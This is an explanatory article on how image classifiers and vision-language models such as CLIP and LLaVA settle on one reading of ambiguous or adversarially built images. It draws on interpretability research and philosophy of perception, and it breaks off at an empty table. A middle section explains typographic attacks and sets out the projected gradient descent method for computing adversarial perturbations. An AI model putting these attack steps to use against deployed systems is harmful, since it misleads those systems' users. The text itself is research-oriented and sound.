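# How vision models resolve ambiguous and adversarially constructed images

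## Ambiguous images, constructed images and the models that read them

An ambiguous image supports more than one interpretation. The standard example is the duck-rabbit, a drawing discussed by the psychologist Joseph Jastrow in 1899, in which two long shapes on one side of the head can be a duck's bill or a rabbit's ears. People usually report one animal at a time, and the other may take its place as they keep looking. A computer vision model also has to settle on an interpretation when it receives this drawing, or an image that someone has constructed to mislead it. In both cases, researchers want to know whether the model selects among properties that the image has already activated inside the network, or draws on something the image did not supply, such as an expectation learned in training or a hint in the question.

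A model's output depends on its type. An image classifier gives a number to each class in a fixed list, and the class with the highest number is the answer. If the list contains a duck and a rabbit, both may get high numbers, but no class stands for "either". A vision-language model answers a question about an image in text, so it could in principle mention both animals. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave the duck-rabbit to five models of the open-source LLaVA family. They asked for a list of every animal in the image and began the answer themselves with the words "I see a". The models then assigned a probability to every possible next fragment of text, including "bird", "du" (as in duck) and "rabb" (as in rabbit). With the drawing upright, all five gave the duck reading the higher probability, and their answers mostly named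 only one animal.

### How an image becomes vectors

The vision encoder is the part of a model that turns an image into vectors. LLaVA's encoder is a vision transformer, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts an image of H × W pixels into squares P pixels wide, which gives N = HW/P² patches. A 336 × 336 image with 14-pixel patches gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, since every pixel has three colour values. The network multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length (1,024 entries in the "Large" version), then adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The result is a patch token. The network also includes one more learned vector in the sequence of tokens, the CLS token (short for "class"), which corresponds to no part of the image and gathers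 information about the whole.

A stack of layers, 24 in the Large version, then updates all the tokens. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a step called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that transforms each token separately. Neither step overwrites what is there. Each computes a vector and adds it to the token z:

z′ = z + Attention(z)

z″ = z′ + MLP(z′)

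These equations leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. The paper is about language models, but the same arithmetic holds for images.

An attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel. For a given token, each head computes a weight for every token in the sequence, and the weights sum to one. The head multiplies the tokens' vectors by a learned matrix, takes the weighted sum and adds it to the receiving token. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) distinguish where information comes from, which the weights determine, from what information is passed on, which the matrix determines. For example, the weights might select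 a patch with an apple in it as a source for the CLS token, and the matrix might pass on the apple's redness. Attention can link any two patches from the first layer on, whereas convolutional networks, the older design for image classifiers, build up from small neighbourhoods.

Because the final CLS token is a sum, researchers can split it into the contributions of individual layers and heads. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) did this for several CLIP-type encoders, whose training the next part describes, in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. Replacing the direct contributions of all MLPs with their averages over many images lowered classification accuracy by only one to three percentage points. Nearly all of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers. The method measures only direct contributions to the sum, so an early layer may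 still matter a great deal through its effect on later ones. Some of the late heads were recognisably specialised, and one encoder had separate heads for shapes, textures, letters and animals. When a picture's shape and texture disagree, or an object and a word printed on it, the conflicting evidence may therefore arrive through different heads.

### Scores, probabilities and captions

In the simplest classifier, one more learned vector wᵢ for each class turns the final vector h into a score. The score, or logit, is the dot product zᵢ = wᵢ · h: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. It is high when h points in the direction of wᵢ. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

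pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If duck and rabbit are the only classes and their logits are 4 and 3, softmax gives probabilities of 73% and 27%. Logits of 9 and 8 give the same result, because softmax depends only on the difference between them. An even split can therefore come from strong evidence for both animals or from hardly any for either, so the probabilities alone don't show how strong the evidence is.

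CLIP does without a fixed list of classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder together with a text encoder on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs. Training pushed up the similarity between the vector of an image and the vector of its own text, and pushed down the similarity between the image and every other text in the batch. The measure is cosine similarity, where u is the image vector and v the text vector:

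sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, not their lengths. To classify the duck-rabbit with CLIP, a user writes one caption per candidate, such as "A photo of a duck." and "A photo of a rabbit." The model computes the image's similarity to each caption, multiplies each similarity by a learned scale factor and applies softmax. The factor can be as large as 100, so a very small difference in angle can produce a preference that looks confident. At that value, a gap of 0.01 between the two similarities becomes a gap of 1 between logits, which softmax turns into a 73-to-27 split.

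The wording of the captions also affects how CLIP classifies an image. Adding "A photo of a" before the class name improved its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by 1.3% over the name alone. Radford and colleagues also point out that a class name alone can be ambiguous, since ImageNet has separate classes for construction cranes and the birds called cranes.

### From encoder to language model

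*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first LLaVA, which connects CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, a language model. A language model represents each fragment of text (a token) as a vector. LLaVA multiplies the encoder's output by a learned projection matrix to produce image vectors of the same length as the text vectors, and the language model processes them together. The first stage of training, on 595,000 captioned images, updated only the projection matrix. The second stage also updated the language model, but the encoder stayed fixed.

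Later versions keep the same design but change some components. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes the connector in LLaVA-1.5 as a two-layer network instead of the single matrix. According to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), the version with 7 billion parameters has 24 layers in its encoder and 32 in its language model. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a system that takes in an image as 576 patches, from which the connector produces 576 visual tokens that precede the question's tokens. In the configuration described in *X-LLaVA* (2024), the connector expands each of the 576 vectors from 1,024 entries to 5,120.

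CLIP compares captions with a single vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA's language model receives a vector for each patch. Evidence from the area around the rabbit's mouth and evidence from the duck's bill can therefore reach it separately. LLaVA's encoder processes the image without access to the prompt, so its output is the same whether the prompt mentions ducks, rabbits or neither. If a hint in the prompt changes LLaVA's reading, the change must happen after the encoder. Some other vision-language models, such as those in the BLIP family, let the instruction influence how they extract visual features.

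The language model writes its answer one token at a time. It computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, applies softmax, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

p(answer | image, question) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Each new token depends on the ones before it, so once "bird" appears, it becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer.

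The product also lets researchers force a model to choose between labels. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024) supplied two labels for each of 29 pictures and computed how probable each label was as the model's answer. This let them compare text-writing models with CLIP on the same scale. In a separate test, they asked the models to describe the image. Results from the two tests may differ, because a forced choice measures which of two labels a model rates as more probable, even if it would have used neither in its own description.

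### Features as directions

The 1,024 entries of a token do not come with labels such as "bill" or "ears". Most work on the inside of these models assumes that a property of the input, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, the vectors that a layer produces. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, state the assumption as a formula for the activation vector h of an input x:

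h(x) ≈ Σⱼ aⱼ(x) vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the direction of feature j, and aⱼ(x) measures how strongly the input x activates that feature. A testable consequence of the assumption is that if two images differ mainly in one feature, their activation vectors should differ by roughly a multiple of that feature's direction. Researchers have found many such directions with linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) and sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features). Adding or removing a direction often changes the output in the expected way. However, the formula is only approximate, and no one has shown that everything a network represents takes this form.

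For a picture like the duck-rabbit the formula has a useful property: several coefficients can be large at once. A toy version of the drawing might activate a "bill" direction at 0.9 and an "ears" direction at 0.7. If h is this weighted sum, the logit for a class splits in the same way:

zᵢ = wᵢ · h ≈ Σⱼ aⱼ(x) (wᵢ · vⱼ)

Each feature adds to a class's score its strength multiplied by how closely the class vector aligns with it. The model may answer "duck" while the feature for the rabbit's ears is also active in the vector that produced the answer. Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, reports such joint activation in LLaVA's encoder for most of the pictures in the study. A network may also represent more features than its vectors have dimensions, which is called superposition, and some feature directions must then overlap.

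### Kinds of image

A bistable image has two incompatible readings, and people usually see one at a time. In the duck-rabbit, the same part of the drawing can be seen as either animal, and the young-old woman is ambiguous in the same way. The Necker cube is a wire frame with ambiguous depth, so a viewer can see it as if from above or from below.

In figure-ground pictures, it is unclear which part is the object and which is the background. The central shape in the Rubin vase can be seen as a vase or as the gap between two faces in profile. The raven-bear, which appears in both Panagopoulou's and Takatsuki's experiments, has the same structure. Takatsuki and colleagues note that a model can more easily treat such a picture as containing two things, because the ambiguity doesn't come from one region having two identities.

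Visual anagrams are images that look like something different when rotated or reflected. In 2024, Geng, Park and Owens published a method for making them with image generators, and Takatsuki and colleagues used it to make 50 pictures like the duck-rabbit, each of which looks different after a quarter turn. They wanted new pictures because a model trained on large parts of the web may have stored what people say about the famous original and could answer without relying much on the drawing itself, which is less likely with a new picture. Depending on the model, the reading reversed at some particular angle for only 37 to 44 of the 50 pictures, and the combined analyses excluded the rest.

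A shape-texture conflict combines the outline of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat's silhouette filled with elephant skin. A viewer can see the outline and the skin at the same time, without flipping between them, and has to decide which one to name the picture after.

Other pictures contain misleading words, such as "iPod" on a paper label attached to an apple. Someone carries out a typographic attack by placing a word in an image so that a model will name the word instead of the object. The object may be ordinary and clearly visible.

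An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to change a model's answer without changing a person's. For example, slight changes to nearly every pixel in a photograph of a duck might make a classifier output "rabbit", while a viewer notices no difference.

### Adversarial perturbations and how to compute them

The usual definition replaces "small" with a bound on distance. Let f be a classifier, x the original image and δ the change, so that the new image is x′ = x + δ. The attacker picks a limit ε and may use any image in the ball around x that satisfies

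‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The subscript p indicates the distance measure. With p = ∞, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. If values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, each of the 338,688 values in a 336 × 336 colour image may change by up to 8, all at once. With p = 2, the distance is the straight-line distance, so a large change to one value leaves less room for changes to others. The image x′ is an adversarial example if f(x′) differs from f(x) or, in a targeted attack, if f(x′) equals a class the attacker chose beforehand.

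Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a common method for finding such an image. For p = ∞ it starts from the original and repeats four steps:

1. Run the model on the current image xₜ and compute the loss L(xₜ, y), a number that rises as the probability of the correct label y falls.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel value, it indicates whether an increase or a decrease would raise the loss.
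3. Move each value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever the total change from the original now exceeds ε, cut it back to ε. This is the projection.

As a single formula, with Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

For a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen class instead. Stevinson and colleagues ran 50 steps of size ε/4 and restarted five times for each image. In the p = ∞ version, a pixel value that keeps moving in the same direction reaches its limit after four steps of that size. The gradients come from one particular network, and the attacker fits the perturbation to it.

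The limit ε stands in for human judgement, which is not part of the formula. Stevinson and colleagues state in words that a person would still classify the altered image correctly. In an artificial task where a known rule determined the class of every input, they could recompute the true class after the attack and confirm that it had not changed. Photographs have no such rule, so for them the researchers followed the usual practice of keeping the original label.

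### What separates the groups

The images differ in whether people can see the second reading, and in whether one answer is correct.

| Kind of image | Example | Can people see the second reading? | Is there a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bistable object picture | Duck-rabbit | Yes, usually one reading at a time | No, both readings fit |
| Figure-ground picture | Rubin vase | Yes, usually one reading at a time | No, both readings fit |
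| Visual anagram | Duck that becomes a rabbit after a quarter turn | Yes, after turning the picture | At the two intended orientations; not at angles in between |
| Shape-texture conflict | Cat outline with elephant skin | Yes, together with the first | Only by convention |
| Misleading word | Apple with the label "iPod" | Yes, as a legible word | Yes, once the question is clear |
| Adversarial perturbation | Duck photograph that a classifier labels "rabbit" | No, by definition | Yes, the original label |

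These differences limit what an experiment can measure. A model that calls the duck-rabbit a duck has made no mistake, so researchers can record only its preference and what shifts it. With a perturbed photograph, they can count errors. The apple with the label is an intermediate case, because "iPod" is wrong as the name of the object but right as a reading of the label. A vague prompt such as "What is this?" does not specify which of the two the user wants, so an apparent error may come partly from the prompt. For shape-texture conflicts, the experimenter has to decide in advance whether shape or texture determines the correct answer, and "accuracy" is then the rate at which the model agrees with that decision.

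Researchers can compare a model with people more directly when people can see the features that support each interpretation. Viewers of the duck-rabbit can point to the bill and the ears, and an experimenter can check whether the same regions drive the model's answer. No viewer can locate the evidence for the new class in an adversarially perturbed image, so researchers have to search the network or the statistics of the training images to find what the altered pixels activate.

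## What it means to select a reading or to add one

An image encoder's weights stay the same from one picture to the next, and the picture is its only input. Its activations are therefore a function of the picture, and information theory limits what a function can do. Claude Shannon's mutual information, I(X; Y), measures in bits how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let X be a picture from some large collection and Y the animal that its artist had in mind. The data-processing inequality states that for any function t

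I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

An encoder can keep or lose the information a picture carries about the intended animal, but it cannot add to it. The same is true of each layer, which works only on the output of the one before, so layer 20 cannot carry more information about the picture than layer 10. If nothing in a drawing indicates which animal the artist meant, no encoder can determine it by processing the drawing further.

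This does not settle the matter in favour of selection, because a model can "add information" to an image in other senses. It can make information easier to read out, contribute an expectation stored in its weights, or take a cue from the prompt.

### Making information easier to use

Mutual information doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages carry a lot of Shannon information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but a reader without that power learns almost nothing from them.

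Their alternative, V-information, limits the observer to a set V of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log f[X](Y) ]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

In the first line, f[X](Y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the true answer Y given X. H_V is the lowest average loss that any permitted predictor can reach or approach. The second line compares this with the best result for a predictor that receives no input (∅). If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals Shannon information. With a smaller V, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can increase the usable information.

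A two-pixel image shows this. Each pixel is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is "same" or "different". The pixels determine the label, so they carry one bit of Shannon information about it. A linear classifier on the two pixels can do no better than guess, so the V-information is zero. If a hidden unit multiplies the pixels, its value is +1 for "same" and −1 for "different", and a linear classifier on this unit obtains the full bit.

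Vision encoders compute many features that a simple readout could not find in the raw pixels. For the duck-rabbit, the encoder's later layers may have one direction for a bill and another for a pair of ears. Computing these features does not count as adding a reading in the sense used here, because their strength still depends on the picture. The model can then select among them.

A model may not use information even when it is in a usable format. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for a task, whether its format is usable, and whether the system uses it. The signals that leave the retina carry useful information about which object is in view, but in a format that needs much more processing. A rat's brain might hold the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable format,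 although texture doesn't help it find the food. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) formalizes two of these distinctions, proving that a representation can carry some information about a property although no readout recovers it accurately, and that a readout can recover a property that has no effect on the classifier's output. A researcher who finds a "rabbit" direction with a linear probe has therefore shown that the information is readable, but needs another experiment to show that the model uses it.

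### Expectations in the weights and cues in the prompt

A stored expectation can change a model's answer without adding information about the picture. Suppose ducks are three times as common as rabbits in the training data. By Bayes' rule, a classifier with accurate probabilities adds log 3, about 1.1, to the duck's logit relative to the rabbit's. This changes the answer from rabbit to duck when the evidence in the picture favours the rabbit by less than three to one. The added amount is the same for every picture, so it carries no information about any particular one and is consistent with the data-processing inequality.

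Vision-language models appear to have expectations of this kind. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) examined cases where five models had answered every preliminary question about the visual evidence correctly. Their final answers were still less accurate when the language of the task strongly favoured a particular completion. In a further test with 100 pairs of captions per model, weakening this linguistic expectation could change the final answer without changing the answers about the visual evidence. The pairs were hard to construct, so this test is better evidence that the effect exists than of how often it occurs. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) attributes the influence of stored knowledge to the language model's training, which involves far more text than image-text pairs.

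The prompt is a second input, Q, so the limit for the whole model is I(X, Q; Y), which can be greater than I(X; Y). If a user knows that the artist meant a rabbit and writes "It starts with 'r'", the prompt adds information about the artist's intention that the drawing lacks. If the user picks the letter by tossing a coin, the prompt carries no information about the intention, but it may shift the model's answer just as much.

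Some expectations arise only when something in the picture triggers them. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) examined images that contradict what a model learned in training, and distinguished "prior cues", which prompt the usual answer, from "grounding cues", which support the correct one. In a picture of a five-legged dog, the head would be a prior cue for "four legs". Masking the image tokens with prior cues improved accuracy on all five tasks for both models, and by more than masking random tokens did. Solved examples in the prompt also moved the models' attention from prior cues to grounding cues, which looks like selection among evidence already in the image tokens. The answer "four" is harder to classify, because it comes from a learned association but also depends on something in the picture. Whether it counts as addition depends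 on whether a dog's head is evidence for the number of legs, which researchers have to decide before they run the test.

### Definitions

Let r be a reading, x the image and c the context, which includes the prompt. A simple model of the logit is

z_r(x, c) = g_r(c) · e_r(x) + b_r(c)

Here e_r(x) is the evidence for r that the image has activated, g_r(c) is the weight on that evidence, and b_r(c) is a contribution that does not depend on the evidence.

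A model selects a reading when it settles on that reading through the weights g. The effect of a hint is then proportional to the evidence for the reading it favours, so the hint has no effect when there is no such evidence. A model adds a reading when it settles on that reading through the constants b. The hint then shifts the logit by the same amount for every picture, including pictures with no evidence for the reading.

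In suppression, the model gives a reduced or negative weight to a reading whose features remain active, so a probe can still find them. Suppression favours the rival reading most when the evidence for the suppressed one is strongest. In interference, one feature changes the readout of another because their directions overlap. If the overlap is positive, more duck evidence raises the readout for "rabbit", even with no rabbit evidence and no change of context.

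Suppression differs from erasure, in which an earlier layer removes the information altogether. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026) reports that networks often keep information such as background texture and let its positive and negative contributions cancel in the readout. In one vision transformer, weakening the response of a fixed group of 384 units by 10% raised the average effect of a background change on one class comparison by about 0.0002 logits and lowered it on another by about 0.0001. The same units opposed the background's influence on one output and supported it on the other, so calling units "suppressors" makes little sense without naming the output. In the language model Qwen2.5, presenting the prompt differently reversed the sign of an edit's average effect, from +0.0065 to −0.0018 logits, with the edit and the candidate answers unchanged.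 These effects are very small and come from a single-author preprint. They illustrate how a weight can change sign with context, but give little indication of how much this contributes to a model's answers.

### A worked example

Suppose the duck-rabbit produces duck evidence of 1.0 and rabbit evidence of 0.8. With weights of 1 and no constants, these are also the logits, and softmax gives the rabbit a probability of 0.45. Now suppose a hint in the prompt favours the rabbit. The hint could triple the weight on rabbit evidence, which makes the rabbit's logit 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, or add a constant of 1.6, which makes it 0.8 + 1.6 = 2.4. The duck's logit stays at 1.0 in both cases, so the probability of "rabbit" is 0.80 in both, and no measurement of the model's output on this picture can determine whether the hint changed the weight or added a constant.

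Selection and addition give different results on a picture that shows only a duck, where the evidence is 1.0 for "duck" and 0 for "rabbit". Selection multiplies the rabbit evidence by three, which leaves it at 0, so the probability of "rabbit" stays at 0.27. Addition raises the rabbit's logit to 1.6 and its probability to 0.65, so the model names an animal that is not in the picture.

A clearer picture of a duck makes it harder to tell selection from addition. With evidence of 5.0 for "duck" and 0 for "rabbit", the probability of "rabbit" is 0.007 under selection and 0.03 under addition. An experimenter might describe the rabbit as absent in both cases, although under addition the hint has added its full 1.6 to the logit. Comparing shifts in logits avoids this mistake. The logarithm of the ratio of two words' probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so an experimenter who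 has recorded small probabilities precisely can recover the shift. Under addition, the hint multiplies the odds of "rabbit" against "duck" by about five.

Suppression complicates the comparison. With a weight of −0.6 on duck evidence, the duck-rabbit image gets logits of −0.6 for "duck" and 0.8 for "rabbit", which again gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.80. The table shows the probability of "rabbit" under each mechanism, with the shift in the gap between the two logits in brackets.

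| Picture (duck evidence, rabbit evidence) | No hint | Selection: rabbit weight × 3 | Addition: rabbit + 1.6 | Suppression: duck weight −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit (1.0, 0.8) | 0.45 | 0.80 (1.6) | 0.80 (1.6) | 0.80 (1.6) |
| Duck (1.0, 0) | 0.27 | 0.27 (0) | 0.65 (1.6) | 0.65 (1.6) |
| Clear duck (5.0, 0) | 0.007 | 0.007 (0) | 0.03 (1.6) | 0.95 (8.0) |
| Neither animal (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 (0) | 0.83 (1.6) | 0.50 (0) |

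Suppressing the duck reading and adding a rabbit reading give identical results on an ordinary duck picture. Testing a picture with neither animal distinguishes them. So does comparing both logits with that of a third word, such as "cat", which shows whether the rabbit's logit rose or the duck's fell.

Real measurements are rarely exactly zero. If a rabbit feature has a value of 0.4 on a photograph of a duck, tripling its weight from 1 to 3 raises the logit by 0.8, which can look like an added constant. To distinguish selection from addition, researchers can vary the evidence for a rabbit and plot the change in the logit against it. In this example, selection gives a line through the origin with a slope of 2, and addition gives a flat line at 1.6. The result still depends on where the evidence scale has its zero, because moving the zero makes part of the selection effect appear as a constant.

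*DO-Bench* (2026) comes close to this design. It combined four strengths of contextual expectation with three levels of visual evidence, and measured how often models of the InternVL2.5 family missed an object. Stronger expectations produced more misses at every level of evidence, and the curves for the three levels were roughly parallel for most of the models. Addition predicts parallel curves for logits, but these curves show error rates. Parallel error rates may hide unequal shifts in log-odds, because a rise from 50% to 60% is a shift of 0.4 and a rise from 89% to 99% is a shift of 2.5.

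### A version of the formula fitted to real models

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, did work in log-odds. They gave four models 2,765 questions, each with a passage of text and an image that supported different answers. For example, the passage might describe a grey sky while the photograph showed a blue one. Their formula for the preference between the two answers is

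s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

The score s is the log-odds of the passage's answer against the image's. The terms e_T and e_V measure how far the passage alone and the image alone move the model from π₀, its preference when it has neither. The weights β_T and β_V are the same for all examples in a dataset.

The researchers blurred the images and replaced words in the passages. They fitted the formula's weights on cases with at most one damaged source, then predicted the answers to new questions with both sources damaged. The formula accounted for 80 to 86% of the variance in three models and 69% in Gemma3-4B, while a rule that followed the more confident source accounted for 45 to 61%. The models therefore seem to blend the two sources. They could also give more weight to visual evidence and still follow the text, because the passage supplied the stronger evidence.

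Barua and colleagues also tried a version with an extra term, β_I e_T e_V, which lets the strength of one source change the weight on the other. If the passage selected among visual features, this term should have improved the predictions, but it made almost no difference. That favours addition, at least for this task. A hint such as "It's Easter" may work differently, because the model has to work out what it implies about a drawing, whereas these passages supported an answer of their own.

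### The argument for selection

The case for selection in bistable pictures combines four premises:

1. The features of both readings are active in the encoder's output.
2. The model's report depends on those features.
3. Context changes the report without changing the features.
4. Context cannot produce a reading for which the image has no evidence.

If all four are true, context must work through evidence that the picture has already activated.

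Agate found joint activation in 50 of 69 pictures, but this evidence depends on the features being named correctly. Researchers call a feature "rabbit" because it responds more to pictures of rabbits than to pictures of ducks, but it may respond to any pair of long, parallel shapes. In that case, its activity shows only that the drawing contains such shapes, and the model interprets them as a rabbit later. Researchers also have to decide how strongly a feature must respond to count as active.

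Showing that the model's report depends on these features requires an intervention, since a probe cannot establish it. When Takatsuki and colleagues set the image tokens that favoured one animal to zero, the probability of that animal fell almost to zero. But an image token carries more than one feature, so removing it doesn't show which feature mattered. They also ran the test without a hint in the prompt, and a report that depends on visual features under a neutral question can depend on them much less once a hint is available.

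Context certainly leaves the encoder's features unchanged in LLaVA, whose encoder never receives the prompt, but it may change them in models from the BLIP family. Even for LLaVA, this doesn't favour selection over addition, because a constant added in the language model would also leave those features unchanged. It also doesn't show how selection would take place. Hints could change what the text tokens attend to in the image, but Takatsuki and colleagues attribute only about 3% of the effect to this route.

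Most of the argument therefore rests on the claim that context cannot produce a reading the image lacks. Takatsuki and colleagues found that when a picture showed a single animal, a hint at the other animal left it "essentially absent" from the output. But they measured probabilities, where an added constant can go unnoticed, as the clear duck in the worked example shows. Comparing logits on the same pictures could settle whether the hints caused a shift. If the shift were zero, addition would be hard to defend for those hints. If it were above zero, suppression could still explain it.

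The argument also covers only the effect of context, not why a model defaults to the duck when the prompt contains no hint. The picture may activate the duck's features more strongly, or the weights may contain a general bias toward birds. A model's default reading could therefore come from an added expectation, even if prompts change that reading by selection.

### Seeing, seeing-as and attention

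Philosophers have long asked a similar question about people. Ludwig Wittgenstein used a simplified duck-rabbit in remarks published with his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). *Wittgenstein's duck-rabbit.2* (Artefacts of Writing, 2021) quotes his starting point, in which someone looks at a face and suddenly notices that it resembles another. The person sees the face differently while also seeing that it has not changed. Wittgenstein called this noticing an aspect, and distinguished the moment when an aspect "lights up" from seeing it continuously.

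In *Wittgenstein on Aspect Perception*, Baz begins from a related remark about two uses of the word "see". In the first, a person can answer the question "What do you see there?" with a description, a drawing or a copy. The second applies to a likeness between two faces. As the philosopher Janette Dinishak explains, someone else may see both faces just as clearly and miss the likeness. Similarly, two people who see different animals in the duck-rabbit could make identical copies of it. This is the distinction between seeing and seeing-as. Agate draws a parallel contrast for models, between a neutral question and a forced choice between two readings, but explicitly does not claim that LLaVA has experiences of this kind.

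An essay on the website Simply Charly argues against calling such drawings ambiguous. The word "bank" has two meanings by convention, whereas the drawing resembles both animals, so the essay says instead that the lines under-determine the animal. It adds that viewers who knew only one of the animals might see only that one. Similarly, a network with no training on rabbits or similar shapes would have no rabbit feature to select. Selection therefore also needs learned knowledge, so "addition" has to mean something narrower than any contribution from training.

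Hanson (1965), in *Patterns of Discovery*, argued that seeing is "theory-laden", meaning that what people know about a thing shapes their observation of it. His main example is the astronomers Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe watching the sun rise. Light affects their eyes in the same way, and they could draw the same picture. But Tycho sees the sun begin its daily journey around a fixed earth, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a fixed sun. Hanson rejected the usual explanation that both men see the same thing and then interpret it differently, partly because people are aware of only one activity. When a wire cube seems to flip, for example, they don't work out a new interpretation, and they are never halfway through one.

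Hanson also drew a figure that looks like a bird among birds and like an antelope among antelopes, and asked whether someone who had never seen an antelope could see one there. In his view, context and knowledge organise the lines without adding another line, just as a plot organises the details of a story without being another detail.

LLaVA's division into an encoder and a language model resembles the two-step account that Hanson rejected for people. Agate locates theory-ladenness in the language model, where the prompt has its effect. This fits Hanson's point about context, but his claim about knowledge also applies to the encoder, because training determined which features it can detect. Hanson would not have applied the idea to machines, since he wrote that robots are blind "however efficiently they react to light."

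*Computationally Reframing the Theory-Ladenness of Observation* (Yamaguchi and Sugio, 2025) restates Hanson's thesis in Bayesian terms and rejects the slogan "theory = prior". It treats a theory as a constraint on which models of the world are admissible. On this account, Hanson's theories are not equivalent to the constant b in the formula. A list of captions similarly constrains CLIP. If the only options are a duck and a rabbit, the list rules out "a line drawing" before CLIP compares the image with any caption.

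Nanay (2010), in *Attention and perceptual content*, argues that attention makes a perceived property more determinate. For example, a person can perceive a telephone's colour as "light" or, more determinately, as a particular shade. Nanay applies this to a square standing on one corner, which can look like a square or a diamond. To see a square, a viewer has to perceive the angles as right angles, whereas a viewer who sees a diamond attends to other features and can perceive the angles less determinately.

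This resembles selection because the extra detail comes from the figure. But selection as defined above reweights features that stay the same, whereas in Nanay's account a shift of attention always changes what the person perceives. Nanay would therefore deny that context can change a human viewer's report while the features stay fixed, at least where context works by shifting attention. The attention step in a transformer is instead a weighted sum of vectors, which may or may not make any feature more detailed.

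In *Ambiguous figures, attention, and perceptual content*, Nanay (2011) answered the objection that people cannot freely choose which parts of a figure stand out. For example, in a grid of nine squares, attending to two opposite corners also makes the other two corners and the centre prominent. Nanay replied that attention is only one influence on how determinate a property is. Attending to two corners presumably activates a pattern in the figure, which then makes those other squares stand out.

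## How interpretability methods test for selection and addition

To tell selection from addition in a real network, researchers have to measure the evidence for each reading and then find out how much the answer depends on it. Linear probes, the logit lens, direct logit attribution and sparse autoencoders are observational methods, which compute something from activations recorded during an ordinary run. Ablation, activation patching and steering are interventions, in which the researcher changes an activation and lets the later layers run on the altered value. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) compares interventions to experiments in genetics, where biologists learned how genes control traits by altering DNA and observing the effects. A feature can be readable from the activations without affecting the output,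 so only an intervention can show that the output depends on it.

### Linear probes

A linear probe for "rabbit" is a small classifier whose input is an activation vector h. The researcher collects vectors from pictures with and without rabbits, then fits a direction θ and a constant k so that the probability

p(rabbit | h) = σ(θ · h + k), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

is high for the pictures with rabbits and low for the rest. A second probe does the same for ducks. If both probabilities are high for the duck-rabbit, the activations contain readable evidence for both animals, as selection requires. This doesn't rule out addition, since a model may hold the evidence and still answer from a learned expectation.

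A probe can also respond to the wrong property. If the rabbits in the training photographs sit on grass, θ may point towards grass. Line drawings also differ from photographs in ways that are unrelated to rabbits but can still change θ · h, and a constant fitted to photographs won't correct for this. Stevens and colleagues raise a similar objection to TCAV, an older method that looks for directions matching human concepts such as "striped". They argue that a correlation between activations and a concept doesn't show that the concept drives the decision. The objection is stronger against a plain probe, because TCAV at least measures how sensitive a class score is to the direction.

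### Direct logit attribution and the logit lens

The final vector in a transformer is a sum of the outputs oₖ of its components, such as attention heads and MLPs. The difference between two logits splits into the same parts:

z_rabbit − z_duck = Σₖ (w_rabbit − w_duck) · oₖ

Each term is the direct contribution of component k to the model's preference for "rabbit", and computing these terms is called direct logit attribution. Layer normalisation rescales the sum before the readout, so researchers usually fix the scale factor at its value from that run so that the terms still add up.

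For example, let the vectors have two entries, with w_duck = (2, 0) and w_rabbit = (1, 2), so w_rabbit − w_duck = (−1, 2). A language model receives the duck-rabbit image and a hint that favours the rabbit, and three components write to the vector that produces the answer.

| Component | Output | Duck logit | Rabbit logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
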